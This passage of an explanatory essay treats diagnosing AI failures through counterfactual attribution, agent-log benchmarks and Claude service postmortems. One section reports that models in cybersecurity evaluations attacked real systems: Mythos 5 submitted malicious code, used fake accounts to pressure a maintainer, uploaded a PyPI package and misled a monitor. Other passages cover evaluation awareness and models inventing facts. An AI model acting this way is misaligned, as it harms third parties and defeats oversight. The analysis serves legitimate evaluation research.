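| Adder A1 | M1, M2 | 12 | 10 |
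| Adder A2 | M2, M3 | 12 | 12 |

M2 gives a result that is 2 too low, and A2 adds 2 too much, so the output of A2 is right by accident. Someone who sees only the adders' outputs, 10 and 12, has good reason to think M2 works, because a fault there should have made both outputs wrong. If each component has a 1% failure rate, A1 and M1 are each about 48% likely to be the only broken part. The program next measures the output of M1, finds the correct 6, and calculates a 94% probability that A1 alone is broken. But A1 works, so a repairer who stopped at this point would replace a healthy part. Only the next measurement, of M2, shows that at least two parts have failed, and one more measurement raises the probability that the broken parts are M2 and A2 to 97%.

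### Automated search for failures

Researchers have also automated the choice of inputs. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model write new ones. This language model can search the web and run code to establish the correct answer. The model under test answers the new questions, and GPT-5.2 judges whether each answer is right.

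The program arranges the questions in a tree, with each new question branching off an earlier one. To decide where to branch next, it gives each question v with parent u the score

(failures among v's offshoots / number of offshoots) + β √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

where N counts how often the program has branched off a question. The first term favours questions whose offshoots the model often got wrong, and the second favours those that the program has explored little. New questions either move to a neglected topic or make a small change to the current one, such as replacing a name.

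Huang and colleagues ran the search on 12 models with five benchmarks as starting points. The models failed on between 31% and 90% of the generated questions. These are not their failure rates in ordinary use, because the search looks for weak spots. A clustering program then sorted the failures into groups. It found 19 groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4 and 2 for failures on the original benchmarks. It left 37% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures and about half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ungrouped. Two earlier methods did worse on Llama-3.1-8B, with 61% and 77% ungrouped. The search cost less than ten cents per question on average.

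Huang and colleagues call such a group a failure mode and define it as a set of failures with a common error mechanism or underlying cause. But the program does not test whether the failures in a group share a cause. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and the program groups failures with similar questions and descriptions. A language model then summarizes each group from a few typical failures, along with some borderline ones paired with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

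All of this comes from inputs and outputs, so observationally equivalent faults end up in the same group. For example, a vLLM bug made Gemma 3 total a food order at $100 instead of $29. A search on the faulty server would probably find a group of failures in adding up orders and summarize them as a weakness in arithmetic. That summary would accurately describe where the model fails, but retraining the model on arithmetic would leave the vLLM bug in place.

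In one experiment, Huang and colleagues intervened on two of the models by training them on the failures they had found. Performance on similar questions improved, with the largest gains at 150 to 200 examples. Changing the weights through training can therefore reduce these errors, but it might do so by compensating for a fault elsewhere.

The pairs of similar questions could still help with diagnosis because they show which small change in the input makes the failure appear. An investigator could run both questions through each test in the signature table. But a search designed for diagnosis would send each question to both the suspect server and a trusted copy, and favour questions on which the two disagree, since a question that the model gets wrong with or without the fault can't help to detect it.

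### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard this can be to ensure. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

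Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack. The model had stated in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated, so a mistaken belief was an obvious possible cause. They took the summary of the run from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue from the edited summary with simulated tools.

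With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered direct questions correctly more than half the time, saying that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Since this information had no effect on the attack, the result is strong evidence against missing information as the cause. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

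Even if the model doesn't suspect a test, a replay can fail to reproduce a failure by chance. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original runs. At that rate, a single rerun would miss the failure 79% of the time, and an investigator would need 13 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

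More runs don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of their study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because training improved or because they notice the evaluation. Either cause would produce a log with no attack.

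Suspicion can change a model's behaviour in either direction, so investigators can't simply correct for it. Models that suspected an alignment test generally held back from the attack, while Mythos 5 often justified continuing by stating that its targets were simulated.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit, which used readings of the model's internal state, connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness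 changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such an estimate would be another stage sensitivity, the rate of bad behaviour with the suspicion minus the rate without it. Someone with the weights could try to suppress the suspicion inside the model, but an outsider can only make the replay more realistic, and may not be able to tell whether that worked.

A mistake about time zones probably depends much less on suspicion than an attack on a stranger's project does. But a bare API call looks different from a session in the product. If the model were more careful in the bare call, changed weights would give 0, 1, 1, the same pattern as a bad system prompt, instead of 1, 1, 1. If the programmer can get the product's system prompt, she can test whether it is at fault by adding it to the bare call. If it is, the failure should return.

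## Attributing one failure to one cause

Suppose the programmer adds the product's system prompt to the bare API call and the wrong time zone appears again. This shows that the prompt can cause the mistake, but not that it caused the one she saw yesterday, because an assistant without the fault occasionally writes "local" too. Evidence that a system has a fault may not be enough to show that the fault produced a particular failure.

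Diagnosability theory covers only whether a fault was present, so a diagnosis can be certain even if the fault had nothing to do with the bad answer. This made no difference in the toy assistant, because healthy runs never contained bad answers. In a real service, an operator can find the harmful line in the deployment history and still not know the counterfactual, which is what the assistant would have written without that line.

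### The probability that a fault was necessary

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much failure rates can reveal about a single case. They define the probability of necessity as

PN = P( no failure if the fault had been absent | the fault was present and the failure occurred )

Nobody can observe the same request both with and without the fault, so failure rates usually give only a range for PN. Write p₁ for the failure rate with the fault and p₀ for the rate without it. If exposure to the fault is as good as random, for example because the operator assigns requests to servers by lottery, and p₁ is the higher rate, then

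(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With the rates of 8% and 5% used earlier, PN lies between 37.5% and 100%.

The range is wide because a fault may prevent some failures as well as cause others. A lower effort setting, for example, might spoil some answers but preserve correct ones that longer reasoning would have changed. Of 1,000 requests that all meet the fault, about 80 fail, and about 50 would have failed without it. If the fault only adds failures, those 50 are all among the 80, and the fault was necessary for the other 30, or 37.5% of the 80. If it also prevents failures, the two groups may overlap less. In the extreme case they don't overlap at all, and the fault was necessary for all 80. Both patterns produce the same two failure rates, so collecting more requests does not narrow the range.

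Tian and Pearl use the term "monotonicity" for the assumption that a cause never prevents its effect. Under this assumption, PN equals its lower limit, which is 37.5% here. They note that courts have often required a cause to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible, since the lower limit then reaches one half. This fault multiplies the risk by only 1.6. Comparing failure rates on a narrower set of queries can raise the lower limit. In the earlier example, a dropped history raised the failure rate from 5% to 20% on queries that refer back to the conversation, so it was necessary for at least 75% of the failures on those queries.

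If the programmer isn't sure that the fault is present, she also has to multiply by the probability that it is. One bad answer raised that probability from 50% to about 62%, so the probability that the fault is present and was necessary for this failure is at least 0.62 × 0.375, or about 23%.

Exposure to a bug is often not random. The history-dropping bug in Anthropic's coding assistant affected only idle sessions, which may involve harder work than most. If the affected requests would have failed 7% of the time without the bug, the lower limit is (8 − 7)/8, or 12.5%. To learn that the right comparison is 7% rather than 5%, the operator needs an experiment, such as switching the bug off for a random half of the idle sessions.

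Combining an experiment with ordinary records can occasionally settle whether a failure would have happened without a given cause. In a lawsuit invented by Tian and Pearl, 16 in 1,000 trial patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which by itself suggests a PN as low as 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The people who avoided it account for all 28, so both of the drug users who died would have lived without it, and the PN is 100%. The numbers are contrived, but they show how misleading a trial's average can be about the people who were actually exposed to the cause.

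### Replaying a run with the same luck

An operator could try to settle a single case by rerunning the request without the fault and keeping everything else the same, including the luck of the draw. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, show how to do this for token selection. Their sampler gives each token i a random number u_i and picks the token with the highest total:

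next token = the i with the largest log p_i + u_i

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its probability p_i. The software saves the state of the random-number generator, a handful of integers per step, and uses it to recreate the numbers during the replay. This avoids storing a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

Suppose a fault lowers the probability of "UTC" from 95% to 60% and raises that of "local" from 3% to 38%. Here are two possible draws, both of which produce "local" when the fault is present:

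| Random numbers for "UTC" and "local" | Totals with the fault | Totals without the fault | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1.1 | −0.31 and 0.13, so "local" | 0.15 and −2.41, so "UTC" | The fault was necessary |
| 0.2 and 4.0 | −0.31 and 3.03, so "local" | 0.15 and 0.49, so "local" | The draw alone was enough |

Under this rule, raising a token's odds against every other token cannot stop the sampler from choosing it. The fault therefore satisfies monotonicity with respect to "local" at this one step, and PN is (38 − 3)/38, or 92%.

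If nobody saved the generator's state, an investigator with the model's probabilities can still infer which random numbers could have produced the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proposes. This gives a probability instead of a definite answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such inference always makes the observed token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. In the example, a healthy assistant writes "local" 3% of the time with fresh random numbers, but 3/38, or about 8%, of the time with random numbers that produced "local" under the fault.

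The answer also depends on the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues note that two samplers can give every token the same probability and still give different results for what would have happened after a change, so a replay has to use the service's actual sampling rule. Reusing the original random seed isn't enough, because if the replay starts from a text of a different length, each random number may be used for a different token. This is a serious problem for a fault like lowered effort. Without the fault, the assistant might reason for another thousand tokens before it answers, and there is no obvious way to match the random numbers used for the original answer to positions in the longer run.

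A replay must reproduce the probabilities as well as the random numbers. Rounding that varies with the batch size can shift the probabilities slightly, and a long answer has thousands of tokens that such a shift could change. The operator should therefore first replay the request with the fault still in place. If that replay doesn't reproduce the original answer, the operator can't attribute a different answer in a later replay to removing the fault.

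It matters that this check compares the replay with the original run, and not only with other replays. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested an agent environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved it in 24 states and continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every discrepancy. The final score was the same in every run, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

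Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be unavailable for models hosted by a company. An outsider can then only compare success rates over many reruns, so Tian and Pearl's limits apply again.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

An agent's log also contains intermediate messages, tool calls and results, so an investigator can ask which step went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well language models answer this question. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and the other was built by hand and has much longer logs. The correct answer for each failure is the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the agent that made it.

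Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It was best at naming the responsible agent when shown the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It was best at naming the decisive step when shown the log one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Picking steps at random would score 19% on the short logs and 4% on the long ones.

The definition is counterfactual, but three experts produced the labels without rerunning anything. They spent 84 hours reading the logs and judging what a correction would have achieved. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

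Results from 2026 look much better, partly because researchers have changed what counts as a correct answer. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) keeps the Who&When labels and traces dependencies between steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from three experts who judged every step independently, and keeps their disagreements. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels and tests whether a proposed correction works.

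| Work | What counted as ground truth | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Rafi and Kim | One step per failure, agreed by experts | 46.0% of steps right on short logs, 29.1% on long ones |
| In and colleagues | Steps ranked by how many of three experts blamed them | Ranking score of 0.82 on short logs and 0.50 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 at random |
| Canale and Soulis | Success after changing one action, minus success after repeating the original action | 51.3 percentage points |

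These scores measure different things, so the table is not a ranking of methods.

### Where the experts disagree

Of the steps that at least one expert blamed in the study by In and colleagues, only 16.2% were blamed by all three experts, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. The two analysts agree about what happened but have different ideas of a correct run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step.

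According to In and colleagues, language models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Experts disagree about causes, so those benchmarks plausibly rejected some reasonable answers. But matching expert opinion doesn't show that the experts found the cause.

Benchmarks differ on which mistake counts as the cause of a failure. *CoLFA* (2026), which tests an attribution method on two benchmarks, explains that the newer one, LongRCA, ignores mistakes that the agents later corrected. Suppose an agent runs the wrong search at step 2, repairs the damage at step 4 and makes a fatal mistake at step 9. LongRCA would label step 9. The formal definition behind Who&When assumes that once a mistake is hypothetically corrected, every later action is right too. Read literally, it would label step 2, although annotators would probably have chosen step 9.

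A method can also match the labels without analyzing the failure. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports attribution scores as a gain over guessing from a step's position.

Deliberately injecting an error lets researchers label where a failure began without relying on judgment. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro does this by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then adding an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report 12,326 such labels. However, injected errors may be easier or harder to recognise than those agents make on their own.

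### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

Canale and Soulis show a language model a complete failed run from a simulated online shop and ask it to pick one step and a replacement action. Five times, their software restores the shop to its state just before that step, executes the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. Restarting from a random step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, beat the placebo by 51.3 points on 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

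GPT-6 Astra came eighth when Canale and Soulis scored models by their repairs, but it would have come first if they had scored agreement with the step that other models chose most often. In one run, nine models corrected an e-mail at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 or 80 points. Two others looked up an order at step 34, which raised it by 60. A replay can confirm two different diagnoses of the same failure, because changing either step is enough to rescue the run. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective repair, even if it is not made at the earliest cause.

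Their sample also leaves out the failures that are hardest to attribute, because they kept only those that an agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from on replay. If an agent fails once through an unlucky draw, almost any restart will fix the run, including the placebo, so the repair being tested will get no credit. That score is correct for the repair, but it doesn't explain why the original run failed.

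When several steps interact, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of steps. Shah has tested this only on artificial systems whose causes were known.

*VERSE* (2026) re-executed recorded runs of coding agents and found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. Knowing the kind may be enough for an operator choosing between fixing the search tool and rewriting the instructions.

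### How Anthropic explained its security incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how an operator attributes causes when it has the full logs, the weights and the ability to rerun the model. Four Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises, separately from the incident the UK AI Security Institute reported. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened without that error, which would make it a necessary cause, but the error doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers' systems once they could reach them.

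In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provisionally concluded that the models attacked because they believed the internet was simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. The September assessment withdraws this explanation and says that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

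The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The original explanation was based on the transcript, in which the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation. But there was also some reason for doubt in the transcript, because the model noted in five places that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, and it never systematically tested which was true.

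Anthropic then ran other tests of rival explanations, including that the model couldn't recognise a real system. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The model in the incident had clearly judged the system to be real for about 1% of its actions. The copies could recognise the evidence, so something in the preceding context must have affected how the model read it.

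Another explanation was that the model would have stopped if it had suspected the truth. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real, such as genuine security certificates. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. When it was told outright that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, but certainty about the facts still mattered.

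Momentum was probably part of the cause. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the permitted targets was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the decision.

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, one with almost the same name as its fictional target, but the same kinds of edits had different effects. Its reasoning described the website as real, and when asked, it said so 89% of the time, which rules out the explanation that it believed it was in a simulation. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding a registration record for a long-established business only reduced the share of reruns that touched the company's system from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The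 two incidents look alike to the victims, but the edits showed that the other model discounted signs that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 assumed it was authorised.

A third model, an internal research system, broke off its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. When Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. Because Anthropic set the name itself, the name can be treated as randomly assigned, and Tian and Pearl's lower limit for PN is (5.5 − 0)/5.5, or 100%. Taken at face value, this means the real name was necessary for the model to stop, even though the model rarely stopped when it saw the name. The true stopping rate with a fictitious name may be slightly above zero, which would put the limit below 100%.

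Anthropic cautions that these reruns keep most of the original transcript, so a model may continue an attack partly because the text already shows it attacking. In the longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the tool results. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal activations. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. That tool can confabulate, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

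The written reasoning also misled an automatic monitor, which accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results.

Anthropic also looked for a single cause in training and didn't find one. Milder forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0% late, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded it. Anthropic had left out some exercises that teach models to accept failure when a task is impossible. When it trained a copy from an intermediate version with a broader set of these exercises, the average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake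 and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The comparison supports that conclusion about Mythos 5's general tendencies, but it doesn't establish that a model trained with those exercises would have left PyPI alone in this run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

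## Service incidents: what outsiders could and could not tell

After its security incidents, Anthropic could rerun a model from any point in the transcript. Customers who noticed worse answers from the company's ordinary products in 2025 and 2026 could examine only their own sessions. Anthropic later published the causes in two postmortems, so we can check how much those customers could have worked out at the time.

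### Three serving bugs in one month

Complaints about Claude's answers began in early August 2025. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback and began investigating only in late August. It found three separate bugs, all active at the end of that month.

| Bug | Models | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | From September 4 | Worse answers |
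| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code |
| Compiler error in token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Worse answers, on some requests only |

The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers configured for Anthropic's unreleased million-token context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

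The stray characters were the only symptom in the table that pointed clearly to a stage of the pipeline. Anthropic's servers normally use top-p sampling with p at 0.99 or 0.999, so a properly working server could almost never put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. A user who saw one could rule out chance and lowered effort and conclude that there was a fault in the scores or the token selection. The user could not tell from the characters alone whether the misconfigured server or the compiler was responsible, since both bugs affected that part of the process. Syntax errors were weaker evidence, because models that are working properly make them too.

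After eight days, Anthropic rolled back the change that corrupted the probabilities, whereas the routing bug lasted thirty days. The difference in symptoms probably contributed to this gap, but the routing bug also affected few requests for most of that time.

Outsiders could also have compared Claude across providers, though few were in a position to do so. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude too, and neither of the two bugs that began in late August reached their platforms. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who sent the same prompts to Anthropic and Google, and got worse answers only from Anthropic, would have had good reason to suspect the servers rather than the weights.

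Anthropic had far better records than any customer but was still slow to find the causes. Its standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random deterioration.

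### A workaround that hid a bug

The history of the compiler error began before the dates given for it. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and it added a workaround for that case.

Engineers later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, which caused that token to be dropped. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

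That exposed a second bug, which the December workaround had been hiding. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

The defect was in code older than the August rewrite, which Anthropic bypassed by switching to an exact method. An investigator who compared the start of the failures with the deployment history would have blamed the rewrite. Undoing the rewrite did stop the failures, so this mistaken diagnosis would also have passed the kind of intervention test described earlier.

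The bug was also hard to observe because it came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. This violates the usual assumption that recording a system doesn't disturb it. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows whether that model was affected.

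Anthropic's postmortem says the company never reduces quality because of demand or the time of day. The compiler bug could still have made quality depend on traffic, because traffic affects batch sizes. A customer who carefully recorded worse answers at busy hours could therefore have found a real pattern but wrongly inferred that Anthropic was deliberately rationing quality.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

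The faults of 2026 were in the product layer of Claude Code. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the software running the models were unaffected. Finding the three changes responsible took much longer.

| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The assistant seemed less intelligent |
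| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. The company's internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. It announced the change within the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default.

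The second change was meant to save money on sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The prompt cache had expired by then, so Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning before the next request. The software should have done this only once per idle period, but it had the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every later request. If the user sent a message while the assistant was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost.

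Because the deletions kept changing the conversation, later requests also missed the cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out faster than expected. Users couldn't see the cache misses, but they could see their remaining allowance. Lowering the effort setting should have made the allowance last longer, since the model generates fewer tokens. So if a user's assistant became forgetful while the allowance drained faster, the evidence favoured the deletion bug over the effort setting. It wasn't conclusive, because a long conversation or a change in the limits could also use up an allowance.

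Anthropic failed to reproduce the deletion bug at first because of two changes unrelated to it. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only on its internal servers. The other was a change in how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related repositories, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

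The third change added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. The postmortem doesn't give the size of that evaluation or the number of others that showed no drop, so part of the 3% could be chance. A similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

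Only the first two changes overlapped, and from April 10 to 16 none of the three was officially active. Someone with dated records from many users could have used this timing to separate the changes' effects, but only after Anthropic published the dates. LeadDev quotes an engineering executive who noted that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that by then users were complaining that the company's responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

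### What one user's logs showed

The most detailed outside investigation began before the postmortem. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD as the person behind a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page, issue 42796. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), gives the full analysis of the 6,852 sessions mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from the logs of one heavy user's work on four projects from January 30 to April 1.

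| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model had been reasoning. Claude Code had stopped storing the reasoning text in early March, but every reasoning block still had a signature. In 7,146 blocks with both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. On this basis, the median amount of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after March 12, though this figure is less certain because there was no longer any text to check the signatures against.

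The audit concluded from these figures that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning, and that hiding the text had kept users from noticing. The share of hidden blocks rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58% on March 8, the day the user reported a decline, and reached 100% on March 12.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the issue and posted the same reply on Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He named two other changes that could have reduced its reasoning. "Adaptive thinking," which lets the model decide how long to reason, became the default when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. He dated the second change, the lower effort setting, to March 3, a day before the date given in the postmortem.

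Here is how the explanations compare:

| Candidate cause | Audit | Cherny's reply | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the reasoning text | Coincided with the decline and concealed its cause | Affected only the display | Not listed |
| Adaptive thinking, from February | Not identified by name | May have reduced reasoning | Not listed |
| Lower default effort, from March | Not identified by name | May have reduced reasoning | Listed |
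| Deleted reasoning, from March 26 | Not identified | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Length limits, from April 16 | Too late for the data | Not mentioned | Listed |

The audit correctly found that the assistant's behaviour had changed, and its broad suggestion that reasoning had been reduced is consistent with the change to the effort setting. But the changes described in the postmortem don't explain most of what the audit measured. The model read 6.3 files per edit in the week of February 2 and only 2.8 two weeks later, which was still more than two weeks before the first of those changes. The estimated amount of reasoning had also fallen by two thirds before that first change, and barely moved after it.

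Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause of the February decline, but a new model arrived in the same weeks, and the audit can't separate their effects. The user's work also changed in early March, from 1–3 sessions at a time to 5–10 or more, across ten projects, and different tasks need different amounts of reading. Some of the audit's most striking numbers are also weak evidence. A script that caught the model trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the user had written the script in response to those incidents.

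The audit also suggests that Anthropic may have rationed reasoning at busy times, but the evidence for this is even weaker. The audit reports that after March 8, the estimated amount of reasoning varied by a factor of 8.8 between hours of the day, compared with 2.6 before. The highest estimate comes from an hour with only 13 samples. Without that hour and another with 50 samples, the factor is again about 2.6.

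A later exchange shows how much a little operator data can add. Some users sent Cherny identifiers for their feedback reports, and he posted a follow-up as bcherny after examining five transcripts from one user. Telemetry showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lowered default as the cause. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably assigning too little reasoning to some turns, and he suggested a setting that disables it.

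Five sessions is a small sample, and rerunning the same requests with the feature off would have been a better test. Still, the transcripts showed which statements were false, and the telemetry ruled out a cause that the user could not have excluded with certainty. Neither record alone could have done both. The postmortem doesn't mention this problem. According to InfoQ, it also leaves out a complaint from Reddit users that Claude Code delegates work to Haiku, a cheaper model. Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the models themselves were not to blame, which is true of the three faults it covers but doesn't settle the cause of every complaint.

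### Tests for a changed model

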